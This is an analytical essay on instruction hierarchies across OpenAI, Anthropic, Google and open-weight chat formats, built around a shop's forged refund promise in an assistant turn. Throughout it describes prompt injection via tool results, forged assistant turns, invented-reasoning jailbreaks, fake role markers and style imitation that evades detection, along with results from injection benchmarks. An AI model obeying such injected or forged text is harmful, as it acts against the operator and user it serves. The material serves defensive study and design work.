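### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, alongside *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The draft ranked the platform (OpenAI) first, then the developer, the user and tools. It already defined assistant messages as the model's own text, even though developers could write them. If a developer wrote an assistant message promising a refund, a model that took this definition literally would have to conclude that it had made the promise itself.

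OpenAI published the newest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the edition reorganises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The edition also renames the assistant "GPT", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements. It rewords the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 edition is therefore still a good guide to how the ranking works.

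That edition has five levels of authority. Root rules are the highest and come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies under it. Most are prohibitions, and no message can override any of them. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. In OpenAI's example, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which all safety policies are off, but the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule.

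System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set them. They let OpenAI apply different rules to different products or to users of different ages. Developer instructions rank below system rules, followed by user instructions. The lowest level with any authority is the guideline, a default that even an implied wish can override. In March 2026, OpenAI gave the example that a user's request to be roasted should generally override the default policy against abuse.

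The shop's returns policy is a developer message here, so OpenAI may add a system message above it that the shop never sees. Developers can invent as many turns as they like, but only OpenAI can write messages with the highest authority.

The division between developers and users is less strict. OpenAI treats their messages interchangeably unless both are present, in which case the developer's take priority. People who build something for their own use therefore don't need to put their requests under a special label to have them followed.

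Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority. The model is supposed to collect candidate instructions from the Model Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes, and follow the rest.

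In the shop's case, the ban on old refunds is a candidate instruction because it is in a developer message, but the promise is not, because it is in an assistant message. The customer's question is at the user level, so the developer's ban would prevail even if the customer demanded that the shop keep its word, and the model should not send the money.

The developer wrote both the ban and the promise, but the promise doesn't override the ban, because authority depends on a message's label and the developer gave the promise a label without authority. A developer who wants to make an exception can write a second developer message saying that this customer should get a refund. That message replaces the ban for this case because it comes later and has the same rank. Developers therefore have no legitimate need for assistant turns to have authority, since a developer message is a better place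 for an instruction.

A higher-ranking instruction can delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none. If the shop instructed the model to follow the refund status in the order record, a tool result marked "approved" could properly lead to a refund. But someone may have tampered with that text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this is odd and ask the user before continuing. The shop would have the same problem if a courier could edit the refund status.

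The promise has no authority, but it is still relevant because it explains why this customer expects money. The new edition has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A good reply would acknowledge the earlier message, say that the assistant cannot confirm the refund, and pass the matter to a colleague. A reply written as though nobody had mentioned a refund would follow the ranking but mislead the customer.

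The ranking also doesn't affect what the shop owes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of the refund rules. If the shop's customer actually saw the promise, the shop may have to honour it whatever the model does next.

Two changes in the October 2026 edition affect the refund more directly. One, Mowshowitz reports, is a new note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The shop's assistant therefore shouldn't get around the ban by asking a second agent to send the money.

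OpenAI also moved the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects, such as payments and deleted files, from the root level to the user level, where developers and users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but relayed an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under a rule that stays at the root level, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, a model that found the refund promise suspicious might guess that the conversation was an experiment, but it should still assume that calling the refund tool would move real money.

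### Anthropic's operators and users

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) ranks parties, whereas OpenAI ranks messages. The principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, are Anthropic, operators (its word for developers) and users. Anthropic sets the outer limits, mostly through training. It rarely takes part in a conversation, so Claude should be suspicious of a message presented as coming from Anthropic.

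Claude should treat an operator somewhat like an employer it trusts within limits. It should follow a reasonable instruction even if the operator gives no reason, as a new employee would. It should treat a user like a member of the public using the operator's service, with slightly less latitude than an operator by default. Operators can narrow or widen that latitude, but they can't give users more than they have themselves. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their place in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator.

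This ordering is looser than OpenAI's. Operators generally outrank users, but users have some protections that no operator can remove. An operator can limit what Claude does for a user but may not direct Claude to work against that user's basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

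Documents, search results and tool outputs do not come from a principal. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains an order, Claude should take into account that the email contains it, but act on what its principals want. In practice this is close to OpenAI's rule for tool messages, but because tool results reach Claude in user turns, Claude has to distinguish them from what the user wrote.

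An assistant turn doesn't fit neatly into a ranking of parties, because Claude isn't one of its own principals and a turn that the operator wrote in Claude's name doesn't look like an operator's instruction. The constitution's most relevant guidance is that Claude should trust a channel of information according to who could have tampered with it. Channels that only Claude can write to are usually safer, though never completely safe. On the API, every developer can write to the assistant role, and in a careless application so can the customer. By this test, Claude's apparent past statements deserve less trust than the role name suggests.

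The constitution's guidance on work with other AI agents also covers approvals that reach Claude secondhand. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check anything consequential against other information. The refund promise is at best such a report, and the operator's system text forbids the refund. No principal has lifted the ban, and the order record is available to check. Claude should refuse to send the money and tell the customer it can't help with this refund.

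The outcome is the same as under OpenAI's rules, but Claude needs more judgement to reach it. OpenAI's procedure excludes the promise because of its label. Under the constitution, Claude has to work out whose wishes the promise expresses, and it could reasonably consider whether the operator put it there on purpose. Even then, the constitution's guidance is to lean towards the more cautious of two conflicting operator instructions. This approach can handle cases that a fixed list of labels doesn't cover, but it gives a skilled forger more opportunity to mislead Claude, because a well-written invented history can make a wrong answer about whose wishes a message expresses seem plausible.

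### System messages inside a Claude conversation

The main reason to add a system message partway through a Claude conversation is to reduce cost. With prompt caching, the provider saves its processing of the start of a transcript and reuses it for the next request, but only if that part stays exactly the same. The system field comes near the beginning, so if a developer adds even one sentence to it, the provider has to process the whole conversation again. A new message at the end leaves the saved part unchanged, so the provider can still reuse it.

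The added message has the operator's authority. Anthropic specifies that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, and over the system field for the turns that follow. If the shop wants to make an exception after the customer asks about the money, the developer can add a system message stating that a manager has approved a refund for this kettle despite the thirty-day limit. The instruction then comes from the operator and is labeled that way, so the developer has no reason to invent a promise and attribute it to Claude.

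Giving precedence to later messages can conflict with the constitution's preference for the more cautious instruction. For example, a later message that makes an exception to allow a refund is less cautious than the earlier ban on refunds. The developer can reduce the doubt about which instruction applies by naming the rule that the exception replaces.

Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed instead of ordering Claude to override the user. Claude's training makes it resist instructions that seem to work against the user, including those in system messages. If the shop sent the promise in error, a message saying so should work better than one telling Claude to ignore what the customer says about it.

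#### Where they may stand

A system message with any content must come immediately after a user turn, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. It must also be the last message or be followed immediately by an assistant turn. It can't be the first message, and it can't separate a tool call from its result. The API rejects a request that breaks these rules. Several system messages in a row count as one.

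Under these rules, the shop's developer can't insert a correction directly after the assistant turn that contains the false promise, because that turn ends in ordinary text. The developer has to wait until the customer writes again. Claude will still read the correction before answering, so the delay does little harm in a chat, but anyone who later reads the transcript will find the customer's message between the promise and the correction.

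System messages can also change which tools Claude has. In a beta feature, a developer can withdraw a tool partway through the conversation, offer it again later, or define a new one. The shop could withdraw the refund tool as soon as its software detects that the order is too old. Claude would then no longer have the tool available, regardless of any promise in the earlier assistant turn. This is firmer than a written ban, which Claude has to weigh against the rest of the conversation.

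#### Messages that expire

Another beta feature lets a developer limit a system message to the current turn. The message leaves Claude's context once a later user message arrives, though it stays in the list of messages the developer sends. Anthropic designed this for reminders in long tasks, where an agent might otherwise accumulate dozens of copies of the same reminder.

An expiring message can expire sooner than a developer expects, because a message that contains only tool results counts as a user message. Suppose the shop adds an expiring reminder not to refund old orders, and Claude then looks up the order. The reminder expires when the record comes back, before Claude decides what to do about the refund. The developer has to add it again after the tool result, or use an ordinary system message, which stays.

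Developers also have to keep sending expired reminders exactly as they first wrote them. They send Claude's reasoning back in thinking blocks, and on recent models a prefix check tests whether everything before each block is the same as when Claude produced the block. Deleting or rewording a reminder makes later thinking blocks fail this check.

If developers write the history themselves, an expiring message may never reach Claude. In an example dialogue, the message is already followed by an assistant turn and another user turn, so it has expired before Claude reads anything. Anyone checking a stored transcript could easily assume that Claude saw an instruction the API had left out. Someone investigating a disputed refund would need to work out which messages Claude could see at each step.

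#### Outside text with an operator's rank

Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web pages into system messages, because Claude follows system text as the operator's instructions. If the shop's software pasted the courier's note into a system message, a line in the note ordering a double refund would outrank anything the customer wrote. By rank alone, giving a stranger's text the shop's authority is a worse error than inventing a promise in an assistant turn, which has no authority to pass on.

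User input is a partial exception. If a customer adds something while Claude is still running tools, Anthropic suggests that on most models the application relay it in a system message, so that Claude fits it into the current task instead of starting again. The application should say that the words came from the user. Claude then has to give the request only a user's authority, even though it arrives in an operator's message. If the customer wrote that the refund ban no longer applied, only that attribution would show that the shop hadn't said so.

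Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they can wrongly treat a system message placed right after a tool result as such an instruction and ignore it. On these models, the customer's extra words should instead go in the user message that carries the tool results, after the last result. Notices from the application should still go in a separate system message after that user message.

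The consequences for the shop depend on what the ignored message contained. If Sonnet 5.5 overlooks a manager's approval that arrives after the order lookup, the customer waits longer for the refund. If it overlooks the operator's notice that the earlier promise was a mistake, it may be about to send the money with only the original ban against doing so. A developer who relies on such notices should test them in the position where they will appear, because on these two models their actual effect varies by position even though their published rank is the same in every permitted position.

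### Google's system instruction

Google's Gemini API has a simpler scheme. In its standard request format, the developer's rules go in a system instruction, a field separate from the conversation. Each turn in the conversation has one of two roles, user or model (Google's name for what other companies call the assistant). The application returns tool results under the user role, so the order record has the same label as the customer's complaint.

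Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't reserve a role for itself. Google can still control the model through training and through filters outside the transcript, but developers don't have to allow for a higher-ranking message that they can't see.

In this format, the system instruction has no position in the conversation, so if the shop changes it between requests, the model reads the new version as though it had applied from the start. If the model promised the refund yesterday and the shop introduced its thirty-day limit this morning, the model would appear to have broken a rule that didn't exist when it made the promise. The developer can avoid this by including the date of the change in the instruction. On Claude, the developer could add a system message at the point where the rule changed, and its position would show the order of events.

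In the refund case, the ban is in the system instruction and the promise is in a model turn. The model should follow the ban, since a system instruction is meant to guide it throughout a conversation. But the format assigns no rank to model turns, so a developer can't cite a rule like OpenAI's, which gives model turns no authority. Within the transcript, the developer can at most add the missing rule to the system instruction, for example that earlier replies can't authorise a refund.

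### Harmony and Qwen3

OpenAI's Harmony format, released in August 2025, has the same five roles as the Model Spec and ranks them from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The assistant and tool roles have low ranks in Harmony, whereas the Model Spec gives them no authority.

The difference rarely matters, because the developer's ban still outranks the refund promise, and a user's instruction would too. It could matter if the promise conflicted only with a tool result. Suppose the developer had forgotten to include the ban, and the order record contained a note from the shop's accounts software not to refund this order. Read strictly, Harmony's ranking would put the assistant's invented promise above the real note. A sensible model would treat the note as better evidence of the shop's policy, but a ranking of instructions doesn't require this. The Model Spec avoids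 the problem by giving neither message any authority.

Whoever runs gpt-oss writes its system messages as well as its developer messages. OpenAI intended the system message mainly for settings such as the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools, and the developer message for what most people call a system prompt. The template that OpenAI distributes follows this division, so if an application labels its instructions "system", the model reads them in the developer message.

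Harmony also divides assistant messages into three channels, one for the model's reasoning, one for most tool calls, and one for the final answer that users see. The developer would put the invented promise in the final channel to make it convincing. The channel labels the kind of text a message is meant to contain, but it is no better evidence of who wrote the message than the role is.

Qwen3's template has four roles and no separate developer message. It puts the shop's rules in a system turn at the start. Although the application labels tool results "tool", the template places them inside a user turn, surrounded by tags that identify them. The model has to rely on those tags to distinguish the order record from the customer's words.

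Qwen3's chat template arranges the text of a conversation but doesn't specify what should happen if a system turn forbids a refund and an assistant turn promises one. If Qwen3 follows the ban, it does so because its training included enough conversations in which the system turn prevailed. The same is true of gpt-oss. Developers can read OpenAI's written ranking of the roles to learn what to expect, but no part of the software compares the ranks or removes the lower-ranked instruction.

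A model may have no separate role for developer instructions. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 had only user and model turns, so developers put their instructions at the start of the first user turn. The shop's ban and the customer's question would both be user text, and the model could tell them apart only by position and wording. It would have trouble distinguishing the shop from a customer who wrote in the style of the shop's rules.

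For open-weight models, the ranking limits only people who can't change the transcript, such as the shop's customers. The person running the model can put the refund in the system turn, delete the ban, or train the model to rank the roles differently, so they don't need to forge a promise in an assistant turn.

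## Whether models can tell who wrote what

These rankings all sort turns by label, and on an API the developer chooses the label. Letting developers write what they like would be safer if the model could weigh each turn by its true source, so that a refund promise the shop invented counted for less than one the model had made. To do that, a model would have to follow the ranking when instructions conflict, judge a turn's role by its marker rather than by how it sounds, and recognise assistant text it didn't write.

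### Training models to follow the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published by OpenAI in April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that many attacks worked because models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. They ranked system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool results. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking, using two kinds of synthetic examples.

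Context synthesis taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones. The researchers split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions: write a poem, use Spanish, and make it twenty lines long. They placed these instructions at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to give the same answer it would have given to the whole request.

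For conflicting instructions, the researchers used context ignorance, which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text tells the model to become a greeting bot. The right answer is a list of verbs, including those in the greeting-bot instruction. To collect training answers, the researchers warned a model to treat any instructions in the text as data, and discarded the cases where it obeyed them anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that the model would behave as though the warning were always there.

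Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. The conflicting instructions in training came from user messages and search results, so this method did not train the model on false assistant turns.

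Ordinary training data probably teaches some of the ranking too. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in chat logs, models almost always obey what follows a system marker, and that each new model learns from such logs.

### How well models follow it

Early tests found large failures. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples of tasks such as extracting verbs, guarding a password and using tools. GPT-4o scored 91.9% when all the instructions were in a single user message, but 70.0% when a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher-ranked one. That was the best result of any model with contradictory messages. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 85.9% to 30.7% and Llama-3.1-70B from 92.3% to 14.0%.

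*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of formatting rules that no answer could satisfy together, such as all capitals and all lower case. Given one rule alone, the models followed it 75–91% of the time. When the system message contained one rule and the user message contained the conflicting one, they followed the system rule in only 10–46% of replies, depending on the model. The models often followed their habits instead, and all six leaned towards lower case whichever message asked for it.

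The same models did much better when the researchers numbered the two rules and stated which one took priority. On simple instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20% to 77%, and it made almost no difference whether the explanation was in the system message or the user message. The model could evidently apply an explicit priority, but it didn't reliably infer one from the roles.

Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning. In a typical task, a higher-ranked message tells the model to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message tries to make it say something else. OpenAI kept the instructions simple so that a model would fail because it prioritized the wrong message, not because the task was hard. A short program checks the answers, because a model acting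 as judge can make mistakes. The tasks also vary enough that refusing everything doesn't earn a high score.

After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. But its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

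The broadest recent test comes from researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 2,323 conflicts on 32 model configurations. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. These are some of the results:

| Model | Kept to the system message against the user | Kept to the user's task against a tool result |
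|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

By these figures, the courier's note is a bigger risk to the kitchenware shop than the customer is, unless the shop uses one of the best models. Models' resistance also depends on what the note asks for. On average, they resisted an instruction to close other people's support tickets 94% of the time, but an instruction to reply in a different language only 46%. Adding a detailed warning about tool results to the system message raised Grok 4.20's score from 31% to 89% but left Qwen3's at about 5%.

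The high scores call for some caution because the researchers wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting one until it works, and because in many cases a model could pass by refusing. Each task also had only one user turn, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle a false promise several turns back. Even so, the best models of early 2026 were far better at this than those of 2024.

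Models find it harder to decide which instruction takes priority when there are more ranks, and the separate labels that earlier sections suggested for example dialogues and summaries would add ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on conflicts among many levels of privilege and finds that skill with two levels doesn't carry over to many. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 39.5% right on this benchmark with up to 12 levels, after scoring over 99% on conventional tests with two. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7%. The benchmark gives each instruction its own privilege value, and the model has to compare these values on the spot. A provider that added one or two roles and trained its model on them could expect better results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted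 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to train models on five levels that accounts for how serious each violation is.

An instruction's position can matter as much as its role. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports an experiment on 14 open-weight models in which the wording of each instruction stayed fixed and only the way it reached the model changed. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, their order largely determined which one the model followed. In both families of Qwen models, putting the earlier instruction in the system role didn't stop the later one from overriding it.

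### Going by the marker or by the sound

A model that obeys the wrong instruction may have misidentified who wrote it, or may have identified the writer correctly and obeyed anyway. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these cases, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text.

Researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of each role from the model's internal activations at a given token. Because the passages were identical under every marker, the probe could only learn to distinguish roles by the markers' effect on the activations.

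The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside one user turn, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the passages were user text was only 2%. The style of the reasoning had much the same effect inside the model as the reasoning marker, and it had a stronger effect than the markers when the two conflicted.

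The result held for other roles. In real conversations processed by four open-weight models, users' words still registered as user text with a probability of 76–88% after the researchers moved them inside tool markers. In the courier example, a line in the delivery note that sounds like a customer's request can likewise register as one, even though the software labelled it correctly.

Role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In one test, the researchers added invented reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests. The attack worked about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models that had almost always refused the plain requests. When another model reworded the invented reasoning without changing its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the injected command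 registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

Length can also weaken a genuine label. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less strongly as system text the further it is from the start of the transcript, and that adding system markers later on didn't help. This might explain why models follow long system messages less reliably. A shop with a long system message would do well to put the returns policy near the top.

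Other attacks fake the role markers. *When Context Gets Root* describes ChatInject, which puts imitation markers in tool output so that the output appears to have a higher rank. Phantom causes similar confusion in retrieved documents.

Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection by memorising familiar attacks, since they don't perceive roles reliably. This is plausible for the four models they studied, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, but it probably understates the effect of role markers. In the water-bottle shop that Kaya and colleagues built, forged assistant turns often succeeded where ordinary user messages failed completely. Ackerman and Panickssery likewise found that bad examples were far more effective with real role markers than with imitation ones. Models seem to use both the marker and the style, and an attacker can often use style to override the marker.

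The obvious remedy is to make the role harder to miss. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. Normally the embedding depends on the token alone, and the model has to work out the role from the last marker it passed. Several proposed defences encode the role in every token. McCauley and colleagues mention one called instructional segment embeddings. In its simplest form, the input for the i-th token becomes

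xᵢ = E(tokenᵢ) + R(roleᵢ)

where E is the usual embedding and R is a second set of numbers, one for each role. The software supplies R, so every word of the courier's note would carry the tool's numbers, and nothing the courier typed could change them. The model still has to learn to use R. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check whether a defence changes how a model perceives roles or only teaches it more attacks to recognise.

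This would help much less against an assistant turn invented by a developer, because that turn would carry the assistant's numbers as a genuine one does. A provider could add an R for assistant text of unknown origin, but it would then need a way to know which turns its model had written.

### Recognising words put in its mouth

Without such outside evidence, a model has only the transcript and its own internal processing of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, reports an experiment on whether that is enough to tell who wrote what. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When they asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Claude typically called it an accident.

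The researchers then repeated the test, but before the forced reply they added the pattern that represents bread to the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern later, when they asked whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to have compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say, which the added pattern had falsified.

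This check doesn't require memory between requests, because when an application sends the transcript again, the model reprocesses everything before the disputed turn and should form much the same expectation of what comes next. A developer who uses an API can't plant a concept in the activations, though whoever runs an open-weight model can. But a random word is about the easiest forgery to spot, and a polite, plausible promise of a refund would be much closer to what Claude might have written. Anthropic also describes this kind of self-knowledge as highly unreliable.

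Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its reply with haggis, and had it report whether someone else had written the opening. On five topics where the model reliably detected such openings, it gave a probability of 56–99% that someone else had written them. They then replaced its stored processing of the question with that of a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its reply, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report who wrote the opening.

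The same study found a separate sign of recognition that appears without asking the model who wrote the text. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that such a signal could support a defence against harmful prefill. However, they tested older models on simple prompts, and it isn't known how the signal behaves in an agent's transcript, where the model's words alternate with long tool results.

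The most direct test, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), used altered text that was neither absurd nor harmful. The researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, started with trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model said, when asked, that someone else had written the text, and whether its final answer returned to its usual preference.

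Claude Opus 4.5 disowned text it hadn't written in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned text it had written. The lowest rate appears to be for invented earlier turns, which developers can still write for Claude models that no longer accept prefill. In 28% of the trials with an invented turn, the model went back to its own preference without recognising the turn as foreign. In another 4%, it recognised the turn as foreign but went along with it.

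Recognising a false turn and resisting it were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across eight models. An unfamiliar writing style mostly affected whether a model recognised the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar opinion mostly affected whether it changed course. Someone who imitates the model's style can therefore make a forgery harder to detect. In one of the study's tests, samples of the model's own answers had this effect.

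Better questions greatly improved detection, and with the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. But warning models in advance about possible tampering also led them to disown more of their own text. The researchers also replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 14 models on this test, would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected, and they rarely did.

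Some apparent recognition came from irrelevant clues. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim authorship of successful work than of failed work. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. In the shop, a harmless software change could leave similar tags on every genuine turn.

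### What a model should do when it notices

The evidence supports labeling turns accurately, because the better models follow the labels most of the time. But it doesn't justify letting developers write assistant turns freely on the assumption that the model will notice the false ones. The ranking depends on a label the developer chose, the developer can imitate the style, and models rarely question a turn unless someone asks them to. A provider can use the model's suspicion as an additional safeguard, but shouldn't rely on it to determine what developers may write.

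Sometimes a model will notice anyway. It could then say so, ignore the turn, or carry on as if the turn were its own.

When a model says that it may not have written a turn attributed to it, people have a chance to correct the problem. If a customer has altered a transcript kept in the browser, the model's objection may be the first sign of it. Objections also help researchers who use invented turns to test how a model behaves in a bad situation. If the model recognises the set-up and behaves better without saying why, the researchers may overestimate its safety, but if it objects, they know that the test has failed. False alarms would be annoying, though. Developers shorten, correct and import turns for good reasons, and a customer asking about a cracked kettle doesn't need to hear that the assistant may not have written its last message.

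The best argument for ignoring the turn is that the application keeps working and the attacker gets nothing. It comes from Wallace and colleagues, who wanted models to ignore conflicting lower-ranked text where possible and to refuse only when they couldn't otherwise proceed. Training and testing have both pushed models this way. Context ignorance, a training method, rewards answers that don't mention the conflict, and Zhang and colleagues mark a model down for asking for clarification. In *Position, Role or Label?*, at most 2.92% of replies that settled a conflict mentioned it or hedged.

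That approach works better for an instruction hidden in a tool result than for the conversation's history. If the model silently ignores a promised refund, the customer gets a confusing reply, and if it ignores a genuine record of a completed refund, it may send the money twice. Either mistake would be hard for the developer to trace, because nothing in the reply would explain it.

A model that carries on when it suspects it didn't write an earlier turn respects the developer's right to arrange the transcript. Most turns that a model didn't write are harmless, and Opus 4.6 often denied writing turns it had written, so a model that acted on every suspicion would be a poor assistant. But a model that carries on may also act on a forged approval, or continue a harmful conversation it would never have started.

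Carrying on therefore seems the right default when a turn affects only tone, format or an unimportant opinion. When an action depends on the turn, the model should check the claim instead of treating its own apparent words as proof, and say what it found. The shop's assistant can truthfully say that it can't confirm the refund, whoever wrote the promise, so it doesn't have to judge whether the turn was forged, which models do badly.

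Explicit statements about authorship are useful in two situations. If someone asks whether the model wrote a turn, it should give its honest judgement and say how uncertain it is. If words invented for the model commit it to something harmful, it should disown them as it refuses. Opus 4.5 did this in one conversation that Wang and colleagues report, where earlier assistant turns had cheerfully admitted to fraud. Pointing out the problem isn't enough if the model then complies. Geng and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-70B pointed out a conflict between two rules, it still followed the lower-ranked rule in 38% of those replies.

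For weaker suspicions, a developer could give the model a tool that reports a doubtful turn to the shop's log. A false alarm would take someone a minute to read, and the customer would never see it. This would catch faulty software and tampering by customers, but not forgery by the developer, who controls the log.

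## Signing the model's turns

Models can't reliably tell when someone else has written a turn attributed to them, but the provider's software could. It would attach a cryptographic tag to each turn as the model produces it, and check the tag when the developer sends the turn back. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already do something similar with their models' reasoning, though apparently none of them requires it for ordinary answers.

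### How a signed turn would work

A message authentication code, or MAC, takes a secret key and a text and produces a short tag. Anyone with the key can check a tag by recomputing it, but it is infeasible to produce the right tag for a new text without the key. The provider makes and checks the tags itself, so it never has to give anyone the key. Cryptographers reserve "signature" for tags that people without the secret key can also check, but providers use the term more loosely.

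A general scheme could look like this (it is an illustration, not any provider's published design):

tag = MAC(secret key; model, account, hash of everything before the turn, the turn itself)

The hash is computed from the system message, the tool definitions and all earlier turns, including the role labels and the boundaries between turns. If it left out the labels, a developer could relabel the customer's words as the shop's without changing the hash.

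Suppose the kitchenware shop's customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The model replies, "We'll refund you if a colleague approves it." The customer then asks when the money will arrive. Only the model's reply has a tag. When the shop sends all three turns back, the provider repeats the calculation on what it receives and compares the result with the tag:

| Change to the three turns | Result of the check |
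|---|---|
| None | passes |
| "Cracked" becomes "scratched" in the complaint | fails, because the earlier text has a different hash |
| The customer's question moves ahead of the model's reply | fails, because the question is now part of the earlier text |
| The reply ends after "We'll refund you" | fails, because the turn itself differs |
| Another account sends an exact copy | fails, because the account differs |
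| The shop sends the conversation to a different model | fails, unless the provider chooses to accept the first model's tags |
| The customer's question changes or disappears | passes, because it comes after the tagged reply |

The last row is mostly an advantage. An application can go back to any earlier point and continue differently, as when a customer corrects a message, and everything before that point stays valid. But the check can't detect whole turns missing from the end of a conversation.

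The provider needs only its key to check a tag, so it doesn't have to store the conversation. But it has to decide what to do with assistant turns that have no tag. It could reject them, or pass them to the model labeled as text of unknown origin. If it treated them as genuine, a forger could leave off the tag.

### Encrypted reasoning without its context

Providers first built such checks to keep reasoning secret, not to prove who wrote a turn. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green examined the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic give developers to carry from one request to the next. He reported that changing any of the encrypted data caused an error, and that the field Anthropic calls a signature didn't seem to contain one in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that this field holds the reasoning itself,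 so it is more like an encrypted message than a tag that authenticates readable text.

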